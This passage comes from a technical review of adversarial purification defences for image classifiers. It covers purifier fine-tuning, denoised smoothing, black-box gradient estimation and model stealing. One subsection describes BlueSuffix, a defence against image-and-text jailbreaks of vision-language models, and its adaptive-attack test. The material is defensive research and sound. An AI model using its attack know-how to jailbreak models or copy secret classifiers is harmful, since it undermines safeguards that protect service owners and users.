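*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* starts with a generative purifier trained without the classifier's loss, then trains it further with that loss. It describes two such purifiers: a generative adversarial network (GAN) built to fill in missing parts of photographs, and an autoencoder trained to restore masked images.

AToP damages the image in one of three ways before purifying it, so that less of the perturbation survives. The first covers a random quarter of the image with square patches, each an eighth of the image's width. The second adds Gaussian noise before covering a quarter of the image. The third repeats the second with four masks that together cover the whole image and keeps only the repainted parts, so every pixel in the final image comes from the purifier.

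Let $t$ be the random damage, $P$ the purifier, $f$ the fixed classifier and $x^*$ the attacked training image. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gen}}(x^*) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cls}}\big(f(P(t(x^*))),\, y\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

$L_{\text{gen}}$ is the loss that originally trained the generative model. For the GAN, it combines a critic network's realism score with a pixel difference. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. As in earlier full-pipeline training, the training attack maximises this loss through the purifier, but it takes one gradient step instead of ten.

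Oddly, the pixel term in the published formula compares the purifier's output with the attacked image, not with the clean original. Taken literally, this term rewards the purifier for reproducing the perturbation, and only the classification loss counteracts it. The paper allows the purifier to reconstruct a perturbation as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly. The classification loss therefore determines which parts of the attack are harmful enough to remove.

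The next table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, before and after this fine-tuning, with WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 59.57 → 72.85 | 63.69 → 80.47 | 38.89 → 43.55 |
| Autoencoder | 44.73 → 59.18 | 45.12 → 65.43 | 38.48 → 40.23 |

The gains are 13 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2 to 5 on CIFAR-100. They reflect two changes, because fine-tuning introduced both the classification loss and attacked images. In a further comparison that partly separates these changes, fine-tuning on clean images gave the best clean accuracy, and fine-tuning on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy.

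The GAN purifier scored 72.85%, compared with the 70.64% originally reported for DiffPure. That is a difference of eleven images on a 512-image test, and both figures come from AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found too weak for randomised purifiers.

### Testing the gains

The next table gives results from the paper's ablation studies, which use a smaller ResNet-18 classifier. The per-pixel attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the last column uses a Euclidean budget of 1.0 and 20 steps of PGD. The attacks average over 20 runs and treat the purifier's gradient as the identity. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

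| Damage to the image | Fine-tuned | Clean | One step | 20 steps | 1,000 steps | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | No | 93.36 | 16.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.04 |
| Masks | Yes | 93.36 | 91.99 | 36.72 | 39.45 | 22.46 |
| Noise and masks | No | 84.18 | 55.08 | 70.90 | 67.97 | 63.09 |
| Noise and masks | Yes | 90.04 | 89.84 | 84.57 | 84.38 | 68.75 |
| Full repainting | No | 75.98 | 67.97 | 70.70 | 70.31 | 26.17 |
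| Full repainting | Yes | 80.02 | 70.90 | 72.07 | 73.44 | 41.60 |

Fine-tuning helped in every test under attack, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better purification. The paper doesn't test the possible explanations against one another, so what follows is interpretation.

The purifier with masks alone shows clear overfitting. It scored 91.99% on one-step attacks, the kind it had trained on, and 39.45% on 1,000-step attacks. Label leaking may have contributed, because the masks leave three quarters of the image untouched, so most of the one-step pattern reaches the purifier. Adding noise disrupts that pattern and shrinks the gap between the two scores to about five points. But ordinary overfitting to a fixed kind of perturbation would probably produce the same results. The random-label test would help distinguish the two explanations.

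The gap for noise and masks may also be small because the attack was weak. Before fine-tuning, that purifier scored 55.08% against one gradient step and 70.90% against twenty. A twenty-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and when it does worse, misleading gradients are usually the cause. Here the attack replaced the gradient of a complicated random purifier with the identity, an approximation that had overstated DiffPure's accuracy by almost 35 points.

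Full repainting raises the same suspicion. Without fine-tuning, it scored 70.70% under the 20-step attack at 8/255 but 26.17% under the Euclidean attack. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1.0, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by 4.6/255, well within the per-pixel budget. The Euclidean attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. But given the 44-point gap, the per-pixel attack probably missed many perturbations that would have worked.

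The Euclidean column is thus the more informative test of the gain. For noise and masks, the best version, accuracy under attack rose 5.7 points, from 63.09% to 68.75%, while clean accuracy rose 5.9 points. Of every hundred images that the pipeline classified correctly when clean, roughly 75 were still classified correctly under attack before fine-tuning and 76 afterwards. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from better recognition of damaged images. The classifier's loss had taught the purifier to restore useful details that the noise and masks had removed, and according to the paper, fine-tuning adds information that helps classification. The share of correctly classified clean images that stayed correct under attack rose substantially only for full repainting, from about 34% to 52%.

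A purifier that adds randomness always loses some clean accuracy, and classifier feedback can recover part of it. This benefit is still useful, but it is smaller than the 13 points in the headline comparison.

### The cost of feedback for diffusion models

AToP works with purifiers that produce an image in one pass or a few, whereas a diffusion model has to run its whole denoising chain for every training image. *AToP* reports that generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them takes 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, which is about 140 times as long. At those rates, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 52 minutes with the GAN and five days with the diffusion model.

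The adversarial diffusion training by Liu and colleagues avoids most of this cost by attacking a one-step version of the purifier. Li, Sun and colleagues use the same shortcut but change what the model learns. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise $n$ in a noisy image. Theirs starts from an attacked image and learns to predict the noise together with a share of the adversarial perturbation $\delta$:

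$$L = \mathbb{E}\, \big\| n + c_t\, \delta - N_\phi(x_t, t) \big\|^2$$

Here $N_\phi$ is the model's prediction and $t$ is the amount of noise. The weight $c_t$ is largest at the highest noise level and falls to zero as the image becomes clean. At the highest level, $c_t$ is set so that subtracting the prediction removes both the perturbation and the noise. DiffPure has no such target, so its model treats any remaining perturbation as part of the image.

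The trainer uses the classifier only to help find $\delta$. It denoises the image in a single step, passes the result to the fixed classifier and moves $\delta$ three times in the direction that raises the classification loss. This requires three gradients from the classifier per image, and updating the purifier requires no more. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the diffusion model's original training.

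With random noise, the trainer would normally have to average each gradient over many runs. Li, Sun and colleagues avoid this by drawing one value of $t$ and one noise pattern per training step and keeping both fixed while they compute the attack and update the model. An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how much this matters. It used PGD attacks with 200 steps and averaged gradients, and the per-pixel test limited the perturbation to 8/255. The last column averages the results of that test and two others that limit the perturbation's length in different ways.

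| Purifier | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Average over three attack types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no fine-tuning | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| Fine-tuned without the classifier | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| With the classifier, $t$ redrawn | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| With the classifier, noise redrawn | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| With the classifier, both fixed | 47.7 | 53.5 |

This is one of the clearer measurements of what feedback adds to a generative purifier. Fine-tuning without the classifier's loss raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.8 points, and including the loss raised it by another 3.7. Feedback added almost nothing when the trainer redrew the noise between attack steps, presumably because the perturbation then failed to fool the model being trained. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.9%. The uncertainties are around two points, so the gain is probably real but not large.

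Adversarially trained classifiers still did much better on the attack they had trained for. The best in the comparison reached 70.7% at 8/255 but fell to 8.5% and 29.0% on the other two attack types, where the fine-tuned purifier reached 49.6% and 63.3%. The purifier's accuracy on those two comes mainly from the diffusion model, since DiffPure already reached 44.3% and 60.8%.

Feedback added even less accuracy against attackers without access to the defended system's gradients. On photographs of house numbers, Li, Sun and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers perturbations from the undefended classifier, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy and the fine-tuned purifier 93.2%. Giving the trainer access to the classifier therefore gains about one percentage point for an operator who mainly expects such attackers.

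A purifier may not need to be trained with the classifier it protects. A purifier fine-tuned with WideResNet-70-16 also protected a smaller WideResNet and a vision transformer, with robust accuracy comparable to that of purifiers trained for each. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that this works because adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers.

### Feedback while purifying

A classifier can also guide a diffusion model at the moment of purification, with no fine-tuning at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, argue that denoising gradually loses the details that distinguish one class from another. An image near the boundary between two classes can drift across it. To prevent this, they add a term to every denoising step:

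$$\lambda\, \nabla_x \log \max_y\, p(y \mid x)$$

The term pushes the image towards the class the protected classifier currently predicts. It does not need the correct label, and the same diffusion model works for any classifier.

The drawback is visible in a linear classifier with two classes. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for the more and the less likely class, the guidance is proportional to

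$$(1 - p_a)(w_a - w_b)$$

which always favours the class that is ahead. If an attack has given the wrong class a probability of 0.6, the guidance strengthens the attack. The method helps only if denoising brings the right class into the lead before the guidance has pushed too far, so the strength $\lambda$ has to reflect how far the classifier deserves trust. That is hard to judge for attacked images.

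Zhang and colleagues report 73.05% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure. They computed the gradients with the adjoint method, which had overstated DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points, so faulty gradients could easily account for the 2.4-point lead. On CIFAR-100, a later comparison reported 40.62% for the guided purifier and 42.19% for DiffPure.

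Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, made that comparison. Some of the same researchers had developed AToP, and they wanted its benefits without the cost of fine-tuning a diffusion model. They agree that an ordinary classifier may point the wrong way under attack, so they train a separate, robust one as a guide. The guide learns to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same image:

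$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(g(x), y) + 6 \max_{\delta \in S} D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

$D$ measures the difference between the guide's outputs. During purification, the guide's gradient adjusts each denoising step to raise the probability of the predicted label, since the true label is unknown, and to keep the guide's output for the emerging image close to its output for the attacked image. Because the guide resists small perturbations, its output for the attacked image should still describe the original object. The diffusion model does not change, and the protected classifier gives no feedback.

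On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method scored 78.12% under AutoAttack and 64.06% under PGD with averaged gradients. The guide seems to add 17 points over DiffPure, which scored 46.84% on the PGD test, but several adversarially trained classifiers of the same design reached 65% to 66% on that test without any purifier. An operator who has trained a robust guide could instead use a robust network as the classifier, which would avoid the slow denoising but lose two or three points of clean accuracy. The case for the purifier is better on ImageNet at 4/255, where it scored 45.90%, against 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

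Even these figures may be too high, because guidance makes correct attacks harder to compute. Each denoising step now contains a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. Kassis and colleagues state that all earlier implementations omitted it. They tested this on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only for guidance. With correct gradients, its accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% under majority voting, and to 2.73% when one wrong answer among 128 counted as a failure.

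With AToP, the trainer needs the protected classifier's gradients during fine-tuning, but the finished purifier runs without them. With confidence guidance, the purifier needs a gradient from the classifier at every denoising step for every image. This is no problem when one operator runs both parts on the same machine. If a separate company runs the purifier, the classifier's owner has to keep a gradient interface open for as long as the purifier is in use.

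### Adapting the classifier to the purifier

Researchers can also keep the purifier fixed and train the classifier on its output. *AToP* cites two earlier methods that train the classifier. In 2019, Yang and colleagues placed a purifier in front of a classifier and applied adversarial training to the classifier alone. In 2022, Ryu and Choi fine-tuned both networks, which took much longer.

Training only the classifier avoids two risks of feedback, because the purifier receives no labels that it could learn to encode and its trainer learns nothing about the classifier. The classifier can also adapt to the blurring and lost detail that purification causes, a problem that AToP's classification loss eased by training the purifier instead. However, the operator has to retrain the classifier, which is often what they chose a purifier to avoid. The retrained classifier may also depend on the quirks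 of one purifier, so replacing a compromised purifier could mean training the classifier again.

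## Training a purifier through queries when the classifier's weights are secret

Most of the purifiers described so far that learned from the protected classifier needed its gradients, but a customer of a remote classification service receives only answers. The customer can estimate a gradient by altering an image slightly and measuring how the classifier's scores change. On small images, estimated gradients train a purifier about as well as true ones. But one pass through a small training set takes nearly ten million queries, about a thousand times as many as researchers needed in 2018 to copy a small classifier from its answers.

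### Randomised smoothing

Query-only training grew out of randomised smoothing, a way to obtain certified accuracy from a classifier $f$. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small perturbation of $x$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies a little, so it can't change the vote much. If the top class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

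$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, and that one rival class gets all the remaining votes. The top class then has to win 84.1% of the votes for a radius of 0.25, 97.7% for 0.5 and 99.87% for 0.75.

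These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each value by about 2.3/255. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, well above the radii that the defences below certify for most images.

Within the radius, the guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who has all the weights. The guarantee is statistical because the system estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of noisy copies.

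### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on very noisy images. With randomised smoothing alone, a standard ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the classifier fixed and puts a trained denoiser $P$ in front of it, so that the vote is over $f(P(x+\delta))$.

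The guided denoiser of 2017 failed because attackers could choose perturbations unlike those in its training set. Here the operator adds the noise, so the purifier handles the same kind of noise in use as in training, and it can be trained without attacks. The noise is random and contains no information about the label, so label leaking through the perturbation is also impossible.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses:

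$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|P(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2$$
$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(F(P(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first loss is the ordinary denoising loss. The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy (CE) between the classifier's probabilities $F$ for the denoised image and the classifier's top label $f(x)$ for the clean image. The stability loss doesn't need correct labels, and a version that used them performed about the same.

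A trainer who has the classifier's weights can backpropagate the stability loss through the classifier. When the weights were unavailable, Salman and colleagues used public networks as surrogates, hoping that the denoiser would also work with the real classifier. The table shows the best certified accuracy, in per cent, at each radius over several noise levels and training settings.

| Defence | ImageNet, 0.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
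|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Denoiser trained with surrogates | 48 | 31 | 12 | 45 | 20 | 13 |
| Denoiser trained with full access | 50 | 33 | 14 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 39 | 59 | 45 | 21 |

On ImageNet, training with access to the real classifier instead of surrogates added only about two points. The surrogates, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, may have done so well because they are closely related to the protected ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, full access doubled certified accuracy at radius 0.5, even though the surrogate version had used 14 different networks, and came within four points of retraining the classifier.

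Salman and colleagues used only plotted curves to compare the stability loss with pixel loss alone. Pixel loss alone gave much higher certified accuracy than no denoiser, and adding the stability loss raised it further in nearly every test. One exception was CIFAR-10 with surrogates and a noise level of 0.5, where pixel loss alone was better at small radii. The denoisers trained for stability also left strange artefacts in the images. The guided denoiser had similarly added noise of its own while improving accuracy.

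They then tested denoised smoothing on commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They passed 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs through a denoiser, sent the results to each service, and took the label with the highest confidence as the answer. Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy images directly. The stability-trained denoisers generally did best, although they were trained with feedback from public ResNets rather than from the services.

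Using only 100 copies per image limited the certified radius. Even if all 100 get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, so the radius can't exceed about 0.38 with $\sigma = 0.25$. The tests on the researchers' own networks used 10,000 copies per image, which raises that limit to about 0.8. A customer who wants certificates must pay to classify the copies for every image, in addition to the cost of training the denoiser.

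### Estimating the gradient from answers

A surrogate has to resemble the protected classifier, but an outsider may not know what kind of network a medical classifier uses, for example, or have a suitable public one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, therefore trained the denoiser on the real classifier's answers, using only queries. They minimised the pixel loss plus a weighted stability loss. The pixel loss needs no queries because its gradient involves only the purifier.

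For the stability loss, write $z = P_\phi(x+\delta)$ for the denoised image, $L(z)$ for the loss and $g$ for the unknown gradient of $L$ at $z$. Take a random direction $u$ of length 1 and move $z$ a small distance $\mu$ along it. The loss changes by approximately

$$L(z + \mu u) - L(z) \approx \mu\, u^\top g$$

Dividing by $\mu$ gives the slope along $u$, and multiplying that slope by $u$ gives the part of the gradient that points along $u$. Averaged over all directions, these parts add up to $g/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, because each direction captures only one dimension out of $d$. Multiplying by $d$ corrects for this. With $q$ random directions, the estimate is

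$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\left[L(z+\mu u_i) - L(z)\right] u_i$$

This takes $q+1$ queries, since every difference uses the same $L(z)$. The classifier has to return probabilities or scores, not just top labels.

The trainer then inserts the estimate into the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\phi L \approx \left(\frac{\partial P_\phi(x+\delta)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} \hat g = \nabla_\phi\left[\hat g^{\top} P_\phi(x+\delta)\right]$$

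On the right, $\hat g$ is a fixed list of numbers, so standard software can differentiate the bracket without access to the classifier. The estimate covers only the classifier's 3,072 input values, although the denoiser has more than half a million weights.

### Why the plain estimate fails

Each random direction also introduces error, because it is not the direction of the gradient. For a small step, the expected squared error is

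$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g\|^2$$

Zhang and colleagues used up to 192 directions. With 192, the factor for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,071/192, or about 16, so the error is about four times as long as the gradient. The estimate typically points about 76 degrees away from the true gradient. Averaging over many images removes some of this error, but not enough to match training with true gradients. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 30.22% with true gradients and 5.06% with these estimates. Accuracy on clean images fell from 71.80% to 44.81%.

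The trainer could instead measure each component of the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. This removes the random error and leaves only a small error from the step size, but it takes 3,073 queries for each image at each step.

### Searching a smaller space

Zhang and colleagues made one-at-a-time measurement affordable with an auto-encoder. Once trained, its encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into a code of 192 numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. They placed the encoder after the denoiser and the decoder in front of the classifier:

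$$x + \delta \;\rightarrow\; \text{denoiser} \;\rightarrow\; \text{encoder} \;\rightarrow\; h \;\rightarrow\; \text{decoder} \;\rightarrow\; f$$

The trainer updates the denoiser and the encoder by ordinary backpropagation, and treats the decoder and the classifier together as one secret model whose input is the code $h$. The gradient to estimate therefore has 192 dimensions instead of 3,072. With 192 random directions, the estimation error shrinks from four times the length of the gradient to about the length of the gradient. With 193 queries, the trainer can measure every component separately.

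The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a ResNet-110 as the protected classifier. Accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy on clean images.

| Gradient | Auto-encoder | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| True | Yes | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| 192 random directions | No | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| 20 random directions | Yes | 42.72 | 29.57 | 17.85 | 8.52 |
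| 192 random directions | Yes | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
| One component at a time | Yes | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

The main result is the rise from 19.16% to 54.87% at a radius of 64/255, or about 0.25. Adding the auto-encoder while keeping random directions accounts for 26.5 points of the rise, and measuring components one at a time accounts for the other 9.2. Even with only 20 directions, the auto-encoder did better at this radius than the plain method did with 192.

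The query-trained purifier also beat the one trained with true gradients and no auto-encoder, even though its own gradients were only estimates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the auto-encoder helps by smoothing the image. When both versions include the auto-encoder, estimating the gradient lowers accuracy by about three to four points at radius 0.5 and below.

At radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues reported 41% with full access to the same kind of classifier, compared with 35.5% here, so the result doesn't show that queries are better than full access. However, they picked the best noise level for each radius. Their surrogates reached only 20%. The increase from 20% to 35.5% suggests that querying the protected classifier helps, but some of the increase must come from the auto-encoder, which the surrogate version lacked.

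A denoiser trained on pixel loss alone needs no queries, and in the tests by Salman and colleagues it did much better than no denoiser. Zhang and colleagues don't report its certified accuracy, so readers can't tell from their tables how much a customer gains by paying for queries at all.

### Larger images

The auto-encoder works less well on larger photographs, where it has to discard more detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on ten classes of ImageNet, compressing each image from 150,528 values to 1,152, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *DeepZero* (2023) later ran the same test without an auto-encoder.

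*DeepZero* is a general method for training networks without gradients. It changes one weight at a time and records how the loss responds. To limit queries, it measures only a small selection of weights at each step and keeps changing the selection. The next table gives certified accuracy in per cent. Both query-only methods in it used 1,152 queries per gradient estimate.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
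|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradients | 89.33 | 81.67 | 68.87 | 49.80 |
| True gradients, auto-encoder | 71.07 | 63.40 | 53.60 | 42.87 |
| Queries, auto-encoder | 63.60 | 52.80 | 43.13 | 32.73 |
| Queries, *DeepZero* | 86.02 | 76.61 | 61.80 | 43.05 |

At radius 0.5, the auto-encoder lowers accuracy by 15 points even with true gradients, and estimating the gradient lowers it by another 10. *DeepZero* recovers most of this combined loss and is seven points below training with true gradients and no auto-encoder.

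Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, changed the denoiser instead. They used a U-Net, as in the guided denoiser, and replaced the pixel loss with two more comparisons of the classifier's responses to clean and denoised images. One compares the responses image by image, and the other compares their distributions over many images.

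With 192 random directions and no auto-encoder, their purifier reached 77.89% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 38.31% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Their rerun of the plain method by Zhang and colleagues reached 42.34% and 5.01% on the same measures. The 35-point gain they advertise is for clean images, and the gain at radius 0.5 is about 33 points. On STL-10, which has larger images, the version with an auto-encoder reached 47.31% at radius 0.5, compared with 26.10% for the earlier auto-encoder method.

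Verma and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance in the estimated gradients, which they measured at about a third of the variance with the earlier denoiser. But the relative error of the gradient estimate at the classifier's input depends only on $d$ and $q$, not on the purifier. The U-Net may pass less of that error on to its weights, or it may be a better denoiser, since it also improved results with true gradients.

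Some details make these results hard to rely on. With the auto-encoder, 100 queries gave higher certified accuracy than 192 at every radius above zero, with a gap of seven points at radius 0.75 (30.22% against 23.21%). More information should not make the purifier worse, so results may vary widely between runs. The published loss adds the similarity between the classifier's outputs for clean and denoised images. Minimising it would push the outputs apart, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign. Another term uses the classifier's "features", which a service that returns only scores would not provide.

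### The query bill

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every image takes 193 queries per pass. For 50,000 training images, that makes

$$193 \times 50{,}000 = 9.65 \text{ million}$$

queries. They don't report a total, but they trained for 600 passes when starting from scratch, which gave the best results. That makes 5.79 billion queries. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $5.8 million, and at 1,000 answers per second they would take 67 days. The ten-class ImageNet test, with its 38,472 training images, needs about 44 million queries per pass.

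Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on their own graphics processor, where a pass took about 29 minutes instead of one. Neither they nor Verma and colleagues trained a purifier against a commercial service. Salman and colleagues tested their denoisers on commercial services, but they had already trained them on surrogates and used the services only to classify the test images.

The next table compares the number of queries needed to train the purifier with the number needed for other uses of the same access. The figure for copying a model comes from the 2018 reconstruction experiments, where the target model was much smaller than a ResNet-110.

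| Use of the classifier | Queries |
|---|---|
| Ten estimated gradient steps against one image, 192 directions each | 1,930 |
| Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies | 10,000 |
| Copying a small CIFAR-10 network from its answers | 10,000 |
| Recording the answer to every clean training image | 50,000 |
| One pass of purifier training | 9.65 million |
| 600 passes | 5.79 billion |

Zhang and colleagues argue against copying the classifier first because, they say, even a model for a task like MNIST takes very many queries to copy. They give no figures, and their own method needs far more queries than the copying experiments did. The stability loss also requires the classifier's answer to each of the 50,000 clean training images. The trainer could train a copy on these answers, which account for about half a per cent of the queries in the first pass.

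An owner who trains the purifier in-house can compute the true gradients directly. Estimating them through queries is useful only to outsiders, who end up with billions of scored answers from a model the owner wanted to keep secret.

### The same estimator as an attack

Attackers used this estimator first. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes ZOO, an attack from 2017 that changes one pixel value at a time, measures the loss through the service's interface and moves the image accordingly:

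$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects pixel value $i$ and $h$ is a small step. This is Zhang and colleagues' one-at-a-time estimate, applied to the pixels instead of the code. The auto-encoder also came from an attack, which searched for perturbations in a small space and used a decoder to turn them into full-size images.

A provider would find it hard to allow purifier training but block attacks, because in both cases the customer sends many slightly different versions of the same image and reads the scores. A query limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop the training. One training pass uses as many queries as ten estimated gradient steps against each of 5,000 images, though an attack may need more steps with such rough estimates than with exact gradients.

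Attackers have also become more efficient. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a later estimator that uses random directions needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than changing pixels one by one. Rough gradients hinder an attacker less than the trainer, because the attacker can stop once one image fools the classifier, while the trainer has to improve the purifier on all images.

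Even an attacker who has learned everything about the classifier can't change the smoothed system's answer within an image's certified radius, apart from the small statistical chance that the certificate is wrong. But the certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations, images that failed certification, or customers who use the same service without the purifier, and it doesn't prevent copying.

### Denoisers that need no queries

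Newer work on denoised smoothing often uses a diffusion model as its denoiser. The procedure in *Beyond Classification* (2025) adds and removes noise much as DiffPure does, but starts denoising at the diffusion step that matches the smoothing noise. Denoising over many steps is slow and lets errors build up, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, so later versions use a single step. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds on diffusion denoisers.

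An off-the-shelf diffusion model is trained without feedback from the protected classifier, so using one avoids both the training queries and the leak. Query-only training is now worthwhile only if it beats these denoisers by enough to justify the queries and the leak. Verma and colleagues found that their U-Net did better than a diffusion denoiser, but they trained both through queries, so their comparison doesn't test an off-the-shelf diffusion model. They also suspected that repeated noise had made the diffusion model's training unstable.

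### Learning from a chatbot's replies

A slope is hard to estimate from a reply in words, but reinforcement learning can still train on the reply. The trainer samples a change to the input, has the reply scored, and makes high-scoring changes more likely. This procedure resembles the random-direction estimate, and *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that the two are the same.

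Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, used reinforcement learning to protect vision-language models, chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. The attacks were jailbreaks, inputs designed to make the chatbot produce harmful content. The defence has three parts. DiffPure cleans the picture, a language model rewrites the text, and a small language model, GPT-2, adds a short suffix meant to help the chatbot recognise a harmful request. Only the suffix generator $\pi$ learns from the protected model's replies, by solving

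$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if a judge, GPT-4o, labels the reply $y$ harmless and 0 otherwise. The other term keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2.

The training replies all came from one open model, LLaVA. Against an attack that combines pictures and text, the defence cut the success rate from 61.02% to 4.65% on LLaVA, and from 62.26% to 9.37% on MiniGPT-4, which was not used for feedback. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash it cut the rate from about 41% to below 0.5%, but DiffPure alone brought it below 3%, so the feedback can have added little. A comparison on LLaVA is better evidence that the trained part helped, because rewriting the text and adding the suffix worked better than rewriting the text and cleaning the picture.

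GPT-4o supplied the training reward and also judged which attacks had succeeded, so the suffix generator may partly have been trained to produce suffixes that GPT-4o scores well. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole defence and reran the original attack on prompts it had already purified. Success on LLaVA rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. But this attacker did not optimise prompts through the purifiers and the suffix generator together, which is the kind of attack that broke the guided denoiser.

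## Training on a copy of the classifier

A trainer who can't get gradients from the protected classifier can collect a limited number of its outputs, train a surrogate classifier to imitate them, and compute as many gradients as needed from this copy. Researchers call this distillation or, when the owner hasn't agreed to it, model stealing. Two groups have built purifiers this way, and both greatly raised accuracy against attacks computed on other copies. But an attacker can also use such a copy to compute effective attacks on the real classifier. In tests from 2025, a few thousand outputs were often enough to train a good copy, whereas the query-only training by Zhang and colleagues took billions.

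### Copies made from top labels

In *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*, Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021) assumed that the defender sees only the classifier's top label. They built a copy of the classifier in one of three ways, depending on what the defender knows about the training data.

A defender who has a quarter or half of the training images uses them to train a GAN, which generates similar images. The classifier labels the generated images, and the copy learns from these and the originals. A defender who knows only the subject and the class names collects public pictures of those classes and has the classifier label them. A defender who knows only the general subject, such as faces, and the number of classes does the same with public pictures of that subject.

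| Images | What the defender has | Classifier's accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A quarter of the training images | 95.31 | 85.79 |
| German traffic signs | A quarter of the training images | 96.45 | 90.34 |
| Vehicles on traffic cameras | Subject and class names | 94.68 | 84.51 |
| Faces of 100 celebrities | Subject and number of classes | 90.32 | 74.58 |

On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on just the quarter of the images reached 58.16%, so the generated images and the classifier's labels for them added almost 28 points. Theagarajan and Bhanu don't state how many queries this took, but they made the copy's training set as large as the original one, which implies that the classifier labelled about 37,500 generated images. That is roughly 1/250 of the queries in one pass of query-only training.

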